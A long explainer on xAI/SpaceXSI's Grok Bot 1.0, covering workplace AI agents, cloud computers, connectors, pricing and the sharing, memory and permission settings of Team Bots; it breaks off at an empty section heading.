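# Grok Bot 1.0: xAI's shared and self-starting AI assistants for workplace teams

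## What Grok Bot is and who makes it

Grok Bot is a workplace product from xAI (now SpaceXSI), the AI unit of the rocket company SpaceX. It supplies AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Each agent, or Bot, has its own name, job, conversation and memory. The product left beta with version 1.0 in November 2026. In *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), SpaceXSI promised Bots that a whole team can share, Bots that offer to take on work without being asked, and faster, more reliable output.

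### The companies and their names

SpaceX bought xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, on 2 February 2026, according to the dated list of posts on SpaceXSI's website. The unit later went by SpaceXAI. On 4 October, Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, posted that he would rename it SpaceXSI, after President Donald Trump had pushed for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", Reuters reported in *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The company has since put the new name on some of its older posts but not others, so announcements from August and September 2026 appear under both names.

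SpaceX acquired Cursor, an AI coding product made by the startup Anysphere, in a separate purchase. It signed a binding $60 billion all-stock deal for Anysphere in June 2026, days after its own stock-market flotation, as Dina reported in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (2026). The merger took effect on 14 August and made Anysphere a wholly owned SpaceX subsidiary, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*. The AI unit treats Cursor as its own in day-to-day terms. In a post on its customer support, SpaceXSI (2026) dates Cursor's arrival in SpaceXSI to that same day.

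That purchase explains why Grok Bot requires a Cursor account. Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* describes the desktop and phone apps as thin clients, good for chat, review and approvals. The apps send each request to Cursor's servers, which call a model and run the job on a machine in Cursor's cloud, according to SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security*. Company sign-on and privacy settings also carry over from Cursor. SpaceXSI's product page, *Meet Grok Bot*, advertises that a firm that already trusts Cursor's sign-on has nothing new to set up there. SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions* warns that nobody can delete a Grok Bot account without also deleting the underlying Cursor account. The Grok chat app is a different program, although SpaceXSI's newest subscription counts use of both against one weekly allowance.

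Grok Bot began as an internal prototype. SpaceXAI's launch post of 11 August, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), says the company's own teams made Bots for sales outreach, marketing campaigns, office operations and bug fixes before anyone outside could try one. The beta opened three days before the merger closed, on desktop and iPhone, to subscribers of three plans (SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium), with a waitlist for large companies. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* treats it as the first product of the xAI and Cursor combination, and an August news report in Chinese by 龙, *马斯克押注AI代理赛道，SpaceX AI推出Grok Bot，对标Anthropic与OpenAI*, describes the two as joint developers. According to the same report, Musk said a larger test would wait until the team had fixed the basic problems of the early one and released Grok 4.6, a new model due that week.

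According to SpaceXSI's list of posts, the beta soon reached more plans, including SuperGrok and Cursor Pro, on 26 August and enterprise customers on 3 September. Team Bots, which an owner shares with colleagues, followed on 28 September, the date on SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026). The exact release date of version 1.0 is less certain. SpaceXSI dates its announcement 2 November, but a Chinese article of 12 November, 钛媒体's *Grok Bot大升级，AI同事开始抢活干*, says version 1.0 was released early that morning.

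### From a message to finished work

A chatbot replies in its own window, and the user then moves the reply to wherever it is needed. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) describes most AI interfaces as built around a session that the user sets up, watches and ends. Grok Bot's designers wanted an agent that outlasts any one session, so the app's sidebar lists Bots, much as a messaging app lists contacts, instead of the old chats a chatbot would list.

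Suppose a marketing manager needs a slide deck for a new campaign. The manager asks a Bot for it in ordinary language, from a laptop or phone, without having to build a workflow first. Cursor's servers pass the request to a model, and work starts on the manager's cloud computer, a rented virtual machine with a browser, files and a command line. The work continues if the manager closes the laptop, because none of it runs there.

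Next the Bot needs access to the material, which it can get in two ways. One is a connector, a structured link to an app such as Google Drive or Slack (SpaceXSI also calls it a "plugin" or an "app"). The manager signs in to Google once and authorizes the link. After that the Bot can request or save files through the connector, while the access token, the digital key that Google issued, stays on Cursor's servers and never reaches the Bot. The other is to open the website in the cloud computer's browser and click and type as a person would. SpaceXSI's *Use the computer and apps* recommends the connector wherever one exists because it is more reliable, and reserves the browser for services without a connector or for visual work that a connector doesn't expose.

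Clicking lets Grok Bot use the many office programs that have no good programming interface and so can't be reached through connectors. But some sites block traffic from cloud computers or show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. Connectors have limits too. A connector can do only what the user's own account can do in that service, and sometimes less. The Google Calendar connector, for example, can create and edit events but can't add a Zoom link to one, because Google's Zoom add-on isn't available to it. The Slack connector posts under the user's own name, not from a separate bot account.

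In an example from SpaceXAI's overview, *Grok Bot*, the Bot then reads the briefs and past decks in the folder, drafts the new deck in the same format and saves it in Drive. The company has promoted saving work in the destination app more than any other step. Cursor's *Introducing Grok Bot* contrasts this with a draft that the user still has to move. In the August launch post, a SpaceXAI employee went further and said that most AI tools get work 90% done, while Grok Bot gets it 100% done. Those figures express enthusiasm and aren't measurements, but saving a deck in the right folder does spare the user the copying and reformatting that a deck in a chat window requires.

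Finally, the Bot reports back and asks for approval before doing anything consequential, such as sending the deck to a client. Auto-review, a separate AI model, checks risky actions first and decides which ones need a person's approval. In nearly all of SpaceXSI's everyday examples, the Bot stops for the user's approval. It leaves replies in Gmail for the user to send, and adds a progress update to a Notion page only after the user agrees.

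A person may have to step in earlier. The Bot can fill in a saved password without exposing it to the model, but it hands control to the user for company single sign-on, a passkey, a bank's card verification or a CAPTCHA it can't get past. The user opens the cloud computer's screen, completes the step and tells the Bot to continue. The user can also watch the Bot click and type live on that screen. They can redirect the Bot mid-task with a new message or halt it with "Stop now", but Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* cautions that stopping does not undo what the Bot has already done.

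### One computer per person

According to the technical documentation, each user gets one cloud computer, and all of that user's personal Bots work on it. This differs from the product page, which has the heading "Every Bot has its own computer." The documentation is the better guide for anyone deciding what to sign a Bot in to.

Users are strongly separated from one another. Each person's machine is a Firecracker microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel (the core of an operating system), memory and virtual devices. SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security FAQ* states that one user cannot reach another's machine. These machines run in the United States, only on Cursor's infrastructure, and customers can't host them on their own premises. Anysphere holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information security that covers Grok Bot. This type of certificate assesses how a company manages security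 in general, so it lends some support to the isolation claim but doesn't test it directly.

All of one user's Bots share files, browser cookies, signed-in sessions and command-line credentials. If an accountant signs an invoice Bot in to the company's bank portal, the recruiting Bot on the same account has that session too. Each Bot has its own screen so that several can work at once, but SpaceXSI describes the screens as work surfaces and tells users not to treat separate Bots as a security boundary. After a Bot is deleted, its files and logins can remain on the machine. SpaceXSI advises using a separate Cursor user for a job that needs its own computer and credentials.

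The sharing is deliberate, so that one Bot can pick up a spreadsheet where another left it and the user signs in once instead of once per Bot. This is reasonable for someone with three Bots that sort mail and book dinners, but riskier for someone who handles payroll with one Bot and lets another browse the open web, because a mistake by the second can affect the logins of the first.

The machine keeps files and sign-ins from one task to the next and hibernates when idle. Updates preserve those files and sign-ins but remove any extra programs a Bot installed, and a full reset can lose very recent changes. The machine is separate from the user's own computer, where a Bot can run commands only with permission. By default, it asks every time.

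A Bot acts under the identity of the person who signed it in, rather than its own, and has that person's access. The exceptions are some connectors that a team manages centrally under team credentials.

### Skills, routines and memory

Skills, routines and memory save users from having to give a Bot the same briefing every day. A skill is a saved set of instructions for doing a task. A routine is a rule that makes one Bot run a task on a schedule or after a given event, such as a Slack message or an incoming email. Memory consists of the preferences, facts and summaries of past work that a Bot keeps between conversations.

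A weekly account report uses a skill, a routine and memory. An account manager first asks a Bot to do the report once. The Bot pulls product usage and support tickets and flags customers who look likely to leave, and the manager corrects its mistakes. When the result is good, the manager asks the Bot to save the method as a skill called "Weekly account health". The skill includes the source systems, the definition of risk, the layout, and the rule that contacting a customer always needs approval. The manager then sets up a routine that runs the skill every Monday at eight and posts the list in the same conversation. If a source is down, the routine reports the failure instead of using old figures. Memory holds details that belong in neither the skill nor the routine, such as that this manager wants the riskiest accounts at the top, or that one customer only signs annual contracts.

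Cursor also advises making a task reliable by hand before automating it. It warns that a routine's Test button performs real work, so a test run can change files and call connected tools.

A user can demonstrate the steps instead of writing them out. The "Teach a task" feature, which SpaceXSI is rolling out gradually, records up to ten minutes of work in the cloud computer's browser and turns the recording into a draft skill. Both August launch posts called a method saved this way a "routine", which can confuse anyone who also reads the current documentation.

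Skills are available to all of a user's Bots, while each routine belongs to one Bot. Memory is mostly private to each Bot, but all of them share a few facts about the user, such as name and time zone. The Bot decides what to save without asking, and according to SpaceXSI's *Create and manage Bots*, not every save appears in the chat. No screen lists a personal Bot's memories, so the user has to ask the Bot what it remembers and then correct it or tell it to forget. This is a weaker check than a list would be, because the answer comes from the same Bot. Deleting the Bot erases its memory, but resetting a conversation does not.

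SpaceXSI tells users not to treat memory as a source of truth. For the account report, the Bot should fetch this week's usage figures from the system that holds them, even if it has last week's in memory.

### Which model does the work

Users can't choose the model. Grok Bot selects one for each task, either SpaceXSI's own or another company's, and the choice can change between requests. When the beta came out, Constellation Research said the company did not appear to disclose which models it used. By November SpaceXSI had disclosed that outside models come only from providers on a published list of sub-processors, the companies that may handle customers' data. The FAQ names one outside model, Opus 5.5, from its competitor Anthropic.

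Customers still can't see which model did a given piece of work. The app doesn't show it, and the usage records list only "Grok Bot". Customers therefore can't attribute a good or bad result to the Grok model family based on the product's name alone, and the same routine may run on different models in different weeks.

This matters to companies with rules about AI suppliers, because a team's list of allowed models in Cursor does not apply to Grok Bot. Administrators see a notice saying so when they turn the product on. Under SpaceXSI's agreements, the model providers do not keep prompts or outputs, except for data flagged by their abuse filters, which they may store for investigation. A customer whose contract restricts sub-processors has no setting to change, so it has to contact its account team.

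## What the November 2026 release added

Most of what SpaceXSI announced as Grok Bot 1.0 had already reached users during the beta. Its announcement compares 1.0 with the August beta and lists three improvements since then. According to 钛媒体, the features new in November were video meetings, access through Microsoft Teams, shared app logins for Team Bots, and a step in which an owner or Manager reviews what a Team Bot has learned from other people. SpaceXSI also claimed gains in speed, reliability and efficiency but gave no figures.

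### The release date

SpaceXSI's announcement is dated 2 November, but 钛媒体's report gives the release date as 12 November. The gap is too long to be due to time zones. It could be due to a staged rollout or a post that went online after its printed date, but there is no firm evidence for either.

Both sources are inexact about other dates. 钛媒体 puts the launch of Team Bots on 26 September, two days before the date on SpaceXSI's post. SpaceXSI edits old posts without changing their dates. The beta launch post from SpaceXAI is still dated 11 August but now describes Grok Bot as "available today" to subscribers of SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and several other plans. On launch day, Tech Dev Notes (2026), a log of changes to xAI's website, recorded only the original three plans.

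The official date is therefore 2 November, and 1.0 was public by 12 November at the latest.

### What had already shipped

SpaceXAI mostly widened access during August and early September. Its *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026) added SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and the cheaper Cursor Teams seats ten days after the beta opened. *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) then offered Grok and Cursor Enterprise customers two free weeks and let them invite their whole organization, including people without a seat. New features followed from late September.

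| Date in 2026 | What became available | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Beta on desktop and iPhone | SpaceXAI |
| 21 August | SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and all Cursor Teams plans | SpaceXAI |
| 26 August | More subscription plans | 钛媒体 |
| 3 September | Enterprise access, with network and audit controls | SpaceXSI |
| 28 September | Team Bots, including use in Slack | SpaceXSI |
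| 2 October | Offers of unrequested work from the primary Bot | 钛媒体 |
| 11 October | Email addresses for Bots, and authorized purchases | 钛媒体 |
| 22 October | Pages | 钛媒体 |
| Late October | Handing a post on X to a Bot by tagging it in a reply | 钛媒体 |
| 2 November | Version 1.0: meetings, Microsoft Teams, shared app logins, review of what Team Bots learn | SpaceXSI |

The October dates rest on 钛媒体 alone, so they may be a few days out.

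The table shows that the first two promises of 1.0 were already partly in place before the release. Team Bots had been available for five weeks by 2 November, and people could already share them and invite them into Slack channels. Version 1.0 added Microsoft Teams and, according to SpaceXSI, more flexible sharing with chosen people or groups. The primary Bot, a user's main personal Bot, had started offering to take on work a month before the release.

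According to SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises*, an administrator of a company's Grok Bot team first has to enable the Microsoft Teams addition, signing in with a Microsoft Teams or Global administrator account. A Microsoft Teams administrator then approves each Bot separately.

Pages, introduced in late October, are reports and dashboards that a user and a Bot build and edit together. They suit work that people return to, such as a sales dashboard, better than a file that the Bot delivers once. By default, members can share a Page with anyone on their team. An administrator can limit sharing to specific teammates or turn it off, but SpaceXSI notes that Pages already shared stay shared. SpaceXSI is releasing Pages to teams gradually, so a company with 1.0 may not have them yet.

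The email feature gives a member an address at mail.grokbot.com, which that member's Bots can use to read and send mail. It is off by default for teams. When a member asks a Bot in chat to send an email, the Bot sends it once Auto-review allows it or the member approves. Email that a Bot writes on its own, for instance as part of a routine, stays a draft until the member presses Send. Incoming mail can start work only through a routine that the member has set up, which makes it harder for a stranger to put a Bot to work by emailing it.

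### Bots in meetings

The clearest addition in 1.0 is that a Bot can join a call on Google Meet, Zoom or Microsoft Teams as a participant. SpaceXSI's product page shows one, named "Launch Bot", listed among the people on a call.

According to 钛媒体, the user sends the Bot a meeting link and approves its request to attend, and the meeting's host then has to admit it. A user who has connected a calendar can instead have the Bot join scheduled meetings automatically. 钛媒体 doesn't mention other participants approving the Bot, so the host's decision matters most when the call includes people from outside the user's company. The host may be the only outsider who can decide whether the Bot attends.

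During the call, the Bot transcribes what people say. It can answer questions in the meeting's text chat, and SpaceXSI says it will also post there unprompted when it can help. It doesn't appear to speak aloud. The official documentation covered only text chat when 钛媒体 checked it in November.

After the call, the Bot gives the user a summary and a to-do list, and it can answer questions about the meeting later. SpaceXSI's larger promise is that the Bot "follows through after", meaning it does some of the resulting work. Suppose a product team decides during a call to move a launch by a week. A note-taking tool would record the decision and leave someone to act on it. A Bot with access to the team's calendar and launch plan could draft the new schedule and a message to the sales team, then ask for approval before sending anything.

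That makes transcription errors more harmful than in ordinary minutes. If the transcript has the wrong date, the Bot may copy it into the schedule and the message, so someone who was on the call should check the summary before approving work based on it.

Meetings are available on Team and Enterprise plans and to individuals on Ultra, according to SpaceXSI. Enterprise administrators can turn meetings on or off. When they are off, a member's Bots can't join or read meetings. A Team Bot can attend only if its team allows meetings.

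### Faster and more reliable work

The third promise is the hardest to assess. SpaceXSI says Bots are faster and more reliable at using the browser and at complex work, such as documents and presentations. It also claims that tasks now require fewer resources. 钛媒体 also reports more dependable website logins and better connections to Gmail, Google Calendar and GitHub.

Browser work, which SpaceXSI rates as less reliable than connectors, had plenty of room to improve. A Bot that fails to log in can't do any of the work behind the login page, so even a modest improvement in logging in could keep many tasks from failing.

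But SpaceXSI has published no overall success rate, no figure for the speed gain and no before-and-after comparison of resource use, as 钛媒体 pointed out on 12 November. SpaceXSI's customer-support post does give a cost per ticket, but it is dated 22 September, before 1.0, and covers only one kind of work. The claim may well be true, since three months of fixes should improve a beta, but so far the only evidence for it is the company's own statement.

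A convincing test would give the last beta and version 1.0 the same browser, document and slide deck jobs, of the kind customers ask for. Each job would need several runs, because an agent can succeed once and fail the next time. Graders who didn't know which version had produced a result would decide whether it was good enough to use. SpaceXSI could then publish the share of jobs finished, the time each took, how often a person had to step in, and the cost.

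It would also have to record which model handled each run, since a better model could improve the results without any change to the rest of the product. Customers can't see the model, so they can't tell whether an improvement came from the model or from the rest of the product.

The cost figure should include failed runs as well as successful ones, because a version could be called "more efficient" for using fewer resources per attempt even if each usable report costs more. For example, if the beta cost $1.00 per attempt at a report and succeeded 60% of the time, each usable report would have cost about $1.67. If 1.0 costs $0.90 per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time, that figure falls to $1.20. If 1.0 instead costs $0.80 per attempt and succeeds 45% of the time, the figure rises to about $1.78.

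It's also unclear how much of any saving reaches customers. SpaceXSI bases its charge for extra usage on the cost of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, so a job that needs fewer tokens should cost the customer less. A saving on the cloud computers would help SpaceXSI but wouldn't necessarily lower customers' bills. Customers who kept usage figures for a regular routine in October could make a rough comparison with its usage after the release.

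### Prices and plans

Grok Bot comes with the three upper tiers of The X Subscription and has no subscription of its own. The plan also covers the Grok apps, Cursor and extra features on the social network X. The three tiers cost $30, $100 and $200 a month before tax. The two lower tiers, Free and the $8 Plus, do not include Grok Bot. Teams pay the same three prices for each member, according to 钛媒体, and Enterprise customers negotiate with the sales team.

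| Plan | Monthly price | Weekly usage | Personal Bots | Meetings | Team Bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $30 | Base amount | Yes | No | No |
| Super | $100 | 3.5 times Premium | Yes | No | No |
| Ultra | $200 | 12 times Premium | Yes | Yes | No |
| Team seat | $30, $100 or $200 per person | Depends on the seat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enterprise | By contract | By contract | If an administrator enables Grok Bot | If an administrator allows them | Yes |

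The usage multiples come from SpaceXSI's product page. SpaceXSI's *Pricing* instead lists the tiers at 4, 15 and 50 times the usage of Plus, which makes the upper two 3.75 and 12.5 times Premium. This small difference matters less than the missing base amount, without which a buyer can't tell from either set of figures how many tokens, hours or finished jobs a Premium subscription covers.

Ultra gives about 1.8 times as much usage per dollar as Premium. Super gives only slightly more than Premium, since it costs 3.3 times as much for 3.5 times the usage. Even so, one Ultra subscriber reported using 99% of a week's allowance in three days (*Grok Bot Ultra users*, Cursor forum).

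The type of plan can matter more than the price in determining which features a user gets. Team Bots require a Teams or Enterprise plan, so an individual who pays $200 for Ultra can't have one. Meetings come with every Team plan, so under SpaceXSI's rule a $30 team seat includes them but a $100 individual Super subscription doesn't.

The allowance has changed since the beta. In August, SpaceXAI promised that Grok Bot had a separate allowance and that its work wouldn't count against a customer's Grok or Cursor plan. On The X Subscription, that work does count. Cursor's *Plans and billing* describes one weekly pool shared by Grok Bot, Cursor and the Grok apps, so heavy coding in Cursor early in the week leaves less for Bots later. When the pool runs out, the customer can wait for the weekly refresh or pay from prepaid credit, with an optional automatic top-up and a monthly limit.

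Many customers are still on older plans with different rules. Every paid individual Cursor plan includes Grok Bot, as do the older Cursor Teams plans. People with SuperGrok or X Premium+ can link that subscription to a Cursor account to get Grok Bot usage, but they can never undo the link or move it to another account. If a customer has two subscriptions, Grok Bot uses whichever allows more each week, and the customer keeps paying for both. For example, someone who already has SuperGrok Heavy linked and then buys Cursor Ultra gets no extra Grok Bot usage.

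On these older plans, work beyond the weekly allowance goes on the customer's Cursor bill if they have enabled on-demand usage. A monthly limit applies, but a Bot that is already working can finish its run even if that exceeds the limit. According to SpaceXSI, companies can't set a separate spending cap for Grok Bot and have to rely on limits for the whole account.

The plan names are confusing. "Ultra" can mean the older Cursor plan or the top tier of The X Subscription, and "Premium" can mean the $30 tier or an older Cursor Teams seat that cost $120 a month in August. Parvez (2026) called the plans a "jumble" in *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing*.

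A free trial provides a fixed amount of usage, which expires after seven days. Cursor warns that one large job can use all of it, so a small, well-defined task is the safer way to start.

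## Team Bots: one assistant shared by a whole team

A Team Bot's owner sets it up once and shares it with the whole team or with chosen people and groups. This avoids repeating the same instructions to several personal Bots, each of which learns from and works for one person. If ten salespeople each built a personal Bot to prepare quotes, someone would have to explain the discount rules ten times, and again whenever the rules changed. SpaceXSI says its own Team Bots brief account teams each morning, coordinate engineering projects and answer data questions from across the company.

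Everyone who uses a Team Bot draws on the same knowledge, but conversations with it are mostly private. Which accounts it uses depends on how the owner connected them and where a person asks.

### The four parts of a Team Bot

SpaceXSI's launch post lists four parts: context, plugins, credentials and memories.

Context is the written material the Bot works from, namely its instructions, its skills and files such as a brand guide. Digital Matters' *What Are Grok Team Bots?* (2026), an explainer based on SpaceXSI's documentation from early October, gives a limit of 256,000 characters per file, or roughly 40,000 words of English. Files must be in text formats. A staff handbook would fit easily within the limit. A price list that changes every week is poorly suited because the file does not update after the owner adds it.

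Plugins, or connectors, let the Bot work in apps such as Salesforce, Notion and GitHub. Each person can connect their own account, or the owner can configure the plugin for the whole team. Digital Matters explains that a plugin that needs a sign-in uses the account of whoever is asking, while a plugin set up with a key (a long password that a service issues to software) gives everyone the same access, which is whatever the key allows.

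Credentials let a Bot use services that have no plugin. The owner can store up to 25 of them, called "secrets", on a Bot. Enterprise administrators also have a separate feature called "Team Secrets", which supplies passwords and license keys to the scripts that set up members' computers. Bots don't receive Team Secrets directly.

As for memories, a Team Bot has one store for the whole team and separate private notes about working with each person.

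### Sharing a Bot or giving someone a copy

A user can also give a colleague a copy of a Bot. The user chooses "Create a copy", and the Bot builds a template containing its identity, description, skills and routines. The user publishes the template and sends the link, which the colleague uses to add a new Bot. The colleague doesn't get the original's computer, logins or conversation history. The two Bots have separate memories, so correcting one in chat doesn't affect the other.

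A Team Bot has one setup for the whole team, so a correction reaches everyone at once, and so does a bad change. In *Your next sales teammate should be a Grok Bot*, Wang, Robertson and colleagues (2026) say one reason SpaceXSI's sales team moved from individual Bots to shared ones is that when someone improves a Bot, nobody else has to update anything.

Teams may also share copies more widely than they expect, because a new template link is public unless the team restricts it. Anyone with a public link can see the Bot's skills and routines. SpaceXSI turns off public templates by default for Enterprise teams but allows them for other teams. A small company that has written its sales methods into a skill should check this setting before anyone shares a copy.

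A copy makes sense for a colleague who wants to develop the Bot differently. A Team Bot is better when people need the same answer to the same question, such as what discount a customer can get.

The owner can build a Team Bot from scratch in the desktop app or share an existing personal Bot, as long as it runs in the cloud. A Team Bot can't be anyone's primary Bot. Only the owner can change its name and picture, but Managers, who are appointed to help run it, can edit its description and add files, apps and secrets. In October, Digital Matters wrote that only the owner could change the setup. According to SpaceXSI's newer documentation, Managers can also change much of it, so a company needs to trust them as well as the owner.

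### What is private and what is shared

Where a member asks a question matters more than what they ask. In the table below, the information on computers and chat privacy comes from SpaceXSI's guide for administrators. The information on accounts and usage in Slack channels comes from Digital Matters, except for the rule on people outside the team, which comes from SpaceXSI.

| Where the person asks | Whose computer does the work | Whose accounts the Bot uses | Whose usage pays | Who can read the conversation |
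|---|---|---|---|---|
| A member's own chat, in the app or in a direct Slack message | Usually the member's | The member's, after the Bot asks, plus any access that the owner or a Manager has shared | The member's | The member, but not the owner or Managers |
| A Slack channel or group chat | The Bot's own | The asking person's for plugins with a sign-in, plus any shared access | The asking member's, or the team's if the person isn't on the team | Everyone in the channel or group |

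In a member's own chat, the Team Bot shares a computer and browser with that member's personal Bots. Digital Matters points out that the Bot can therefore work on every site where the member is already signed in, while following instructions someone else wrote.

In channels, a Bot uses a computer separate from the owner's and every teammate's, so it has no access to members' browser sessions. This is sensible where many people give the Bot instructions, but it means the Bot can complete a task in a member's own chat and fail at it in a channel, because the website it needs is accessible only through that member's browser session.

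A private chat is hidden from a member's colleagues, but not necessarily from their employer. An Enterprise company can have Grok Bot send each request to the company's own security server for a decision before the model runs.

Routines stay personal even on a shared Bot. If a member asks a Team Bot for a report every Monday, the routine runs as that member and posts the results in that member's chat. Nobody else can see or change the routine.

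SpaceXSI also warns, in its general guidance on Bots' memory, that a Bot can use in a group chat what a user told it privately. It advises telling the Bot if something should stay out of the group chat, which is a sound precaution with a Team Bot too. A member who has discussed a colleague's performance with a Bot should not count on it to judge which parts are safe to repeat.

### In Slack and Microsoft Teams

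Each Team Bot has its own Slack app and handle. Members invite it to a channel as they would a colleague, and anyone in the channel can give it work. An illustration in SpaceXSI's announcement of version 1.0 shows a channel for a headphone launch. A research Bot posts a request for marketing to work feedback into the ad concepts and copies in a copywriting Bot, which makes the first attempt.

A Team Bot can also pass work to other Bots from a channel, which a personal Bot can't do. According to SpaceXSI's *Message and collaborate*, a Bot can hand work over only when it is acting for one particular person. A channel thread is shared, so a personal Bot there isn't acting for anyone in particular and declines. A Team Bot acts for the teammate who mentioned it and can pass the job to that teammate's own Bots. The reply then appears in the same Slack thread.

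That last step can expose private information. Suppose a manager asks a Team Bot in a channel how the budget looks, and it passes the question to the manager's own finance Bot. The finance Bot may have access to figures that few others in the channel can open. The manager is entitled to the answer, but now the whole channel can read it. For sensitive questions, a direct message to the Bot is safer.

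Administrators who have enabled Microsoft Teams can revoke the connection for the whole organization. They can also see which members have linked a Microsoft Teams account and unlink any of them.

### How a Team Bot learns from its users

Team learning begins when a member, during ordinary work, corrects the Bot or explains something its files don't cover, for instance that the finance department now closes its books on the third working day of the month. The Bot identifies this as something the rest of the team could use and proposes it as team knowledge. If the owner or a Manager reviews and approves the proposal, the Bot can use the new fact or method with everyone.

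The review is new in version 1.0. Because the team shares one memory, a mistaken member could otherwise change the answers that everyone else gets. It is unclear how much of the original conversation a reviewer sees. The owner and Managers can't see members' chats, so a reviewer may have to judge a proposal without the discussion that led to it. A cautious reviewer would ask the team before approving anything that changes a number or a promise to a customer.

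According to SpaceXSI, a Team Bot doesn't save personal information about a member for the team, and it keeps what it remembers about working with each member private to that member. If one person likes short answers and another wants charts, the Bot can adapt to both without telling either about the other. A member's own Bots share facts among themselves, but a Team Bot that belongs to a teammate doesn't receive those facts.

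This rule protects facts about members, but confidential business information is harder to classify. Suppose a salesperson mentions in a private chat that a customer's head of purchasing is about to resign. This news is useful to the sales team and isn't about the salesperson, so the Bot might propose it. The reviewer would then have to recognize that someone had said it in confidence.

The people who run a Bot can also teach it directly. *Giving every team a data scientist with Grok Bot* (Xu, 2026) describes Data Bot, a Team Bot that queries SpaceXSI's data warehouse (its central store of data for analysis) and answers questions from other teams. The company had too few data scientists to answer every question, so they wrote their methods into skills that they maintain for everyone. This arrangement suits a Team Bot because the data scientists understand the methods better than most of the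 people asking.

A single source of answers can make errors harder to notice, though. If one Bot gives five analysts the same wrong definition of an "active customer", their reports agree, whereas if each analyst used their own definition, the reports would disagree and somebody would eventually ask why. A team that relies on a shared Bot for figures should occasionally check a few by hand, particularly after approving a new method.

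### One Bot, three colleagues

Suppose Ruth owns a marketing Bot that she shares with Omar and Karen. She has given it the company's brand guide and a skill for campaign reports. Each person connects their own account on Salesforce, where the company keeps its customer records.

Omar asks the Bot how a spring campaign did, and it reports 400 sign-ups. He sees that 150 came from existing customers. The campaign was meant to win new customers, so he tells the Bot to leave existing ones out, and it corrects the figure to 250. The Bot then proposes that the team use this method.

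Ruth has to decide whether Omar's method works for reports other than his own. It works for a campaign aimed at new customers, but it would ruin the report on a renewal campaign, where existing customers are the whole audience. She should approve it only if the wording limits it to campaigns for new customers. Once she has approved it, Karen can ask for a report on a summer campaign and get one that uses the better method without having discussed it with Omar.

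Karen then asks the Bot, in her own chat, to mark a customer as not wanting marketing email. The Bot asks to use her Salesforce connection and works on her cloud computer. It can use Omar's method, but it can change the record only if Karen can. If her account is read-only, the request fails, even if Omar and Ruth could both have made the change themselves.

If she asks in a Slack channel instead, the Bot works on its own computer but still uses Karen's Salesforce access. Everyone in the channel can read its reply, including people who can't open the customer's record.

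The result would be different if a Manager had shared a Salesforce login with the Bot, because Karen's request would then go through the Manager's account. If that account can edit the record, so can Karen, even if her own account can't. Salesforce would record the change under the Manager's account, so anyone who looked into it later would probably start with the Manager instead of Karen.

### The risks of sharing and the settings that limit them

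Any secret, app or file that the owner or a Manager adds to a Team Bot is available in every teammate's chat. That is the purpose of adding a brand guide, but adding a spreadsheet of salaries saved as text would be a serious leak, because any teammate could ask the Bot about it. A shared key can expose even more than a file. If a Bot like Data Bot used one for the warehouse, everyone who could talk to it could ask about any table the key opened.

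The most direct limit is on who can use the Bot. On SpaceXSI's Manage Bots page, administrators can see who has access to each Team Bot and restrict it to certain people or groups. They can also decide who may share Bots. By default everyone may, so any member can expose a key or a file to the whole team by sharing a Bot. Administrators can change this setting to "Admins only", but Bots that members have already shared stay shared, so an administrator who does this should also review the existing list.

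Neither setting limits what a key can do. Cursor advises members to sign the Bot's browser in to accounts that have only the access the task needs, and the same principle applies to keys. For a Bot that only writes reports, the owner should provide a read-only key if the service offers one.

Members also face a risk. A careless owner could write a skill that copies customer contacts into a spreadsheet the whole company can open, and when a member runs it, the Bot uses that member's access. Administrators can add a Team Bot to members' sidebars automatically, and those members can't hide it, which may make it seem officially approved. The Bot asks before it uses a member's connected accounts, and members should check what it is about to do before agreeing. Signing out of websites that no Bot needs also limits what a bad instruction can reach.

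Shared logins are the riskiest kind of sharing, and SpaceXSI leaves them off by default. When an administrator turns on "Allow Shared Logins", a Bot's Managers can share their own app logins, and everyone who uses the Bot acts through them, including when the Bot makes changes. This is convenient because nobody else has to connect an account and the Bot has the same access whoever asks. But the app can't distinguish between members, so it can't use its own permission rules to limit what each of them does. Digital Matters notes that the Teams plan has no audit logs, which leaves a smaller company with fewer ways to find out who asked for a change. A company that wants shared logins would do better to have the Manager sign in with an account made for the Bot, with only the rights its job requires.

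The default for Slack is more open. "Slack Workspace Access" is on from the start and lets people in the company's Slack workspace use some Team Bots without being on the Grok Bot team or linking an account. It applies to Bots shared with the whole organization, and to Bots shared with a whole team if that team is the organization's only one or doesn't belong to an organization. These people's questions count against the team's usage. Slack guests and people in Slack Connect channels, which a company shares with other companies, can't use the Bots this way.

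The people this setting lets in are colleagues, so it is probably the right choice for a Bot that answers questions about holiday policy. The danger is that an owner who shares a Bot with "everyone on the team" may be thinking of, say, the twelve people who have Grok Bot, when the Slack workspace has 300. Someone without a linked account has no connected apps of their own for the Bot to use, so its answers would presumably come from the shared files and keys, which need care. An administrator can turn the setting off, and an owner can avoid it for a single Bot by sharing that Bot with chosen people or groups instead.

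Approvals are also weaker in shared chats. Grok Bot doesn't show approval requests in group chats, and where nobody can answer a request, a Team Bot runs without Auto-review unless an Enterprise administrator enforces it.

The October version of Cursor's guide for administrators covers only who can use each Team Bot. It doesn't include the settings for Bot sharing, shared logins and Slack access, so a company that reviewed its settings when Team Bots first came out has new ones to check. All three are available on the Teams and Enterprise plans.

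As a last resort, an administrator can delete any Bot on the team, including personal ones that the administrator can't open. Deleting a Team Bot removes it and its Slack app for everyone, erases its memory, and can't be undone. If the only problem is that too many people can use the Bot, it is better to narrow its access, which preserves what it has learned.

### How Slackbot handles permissions

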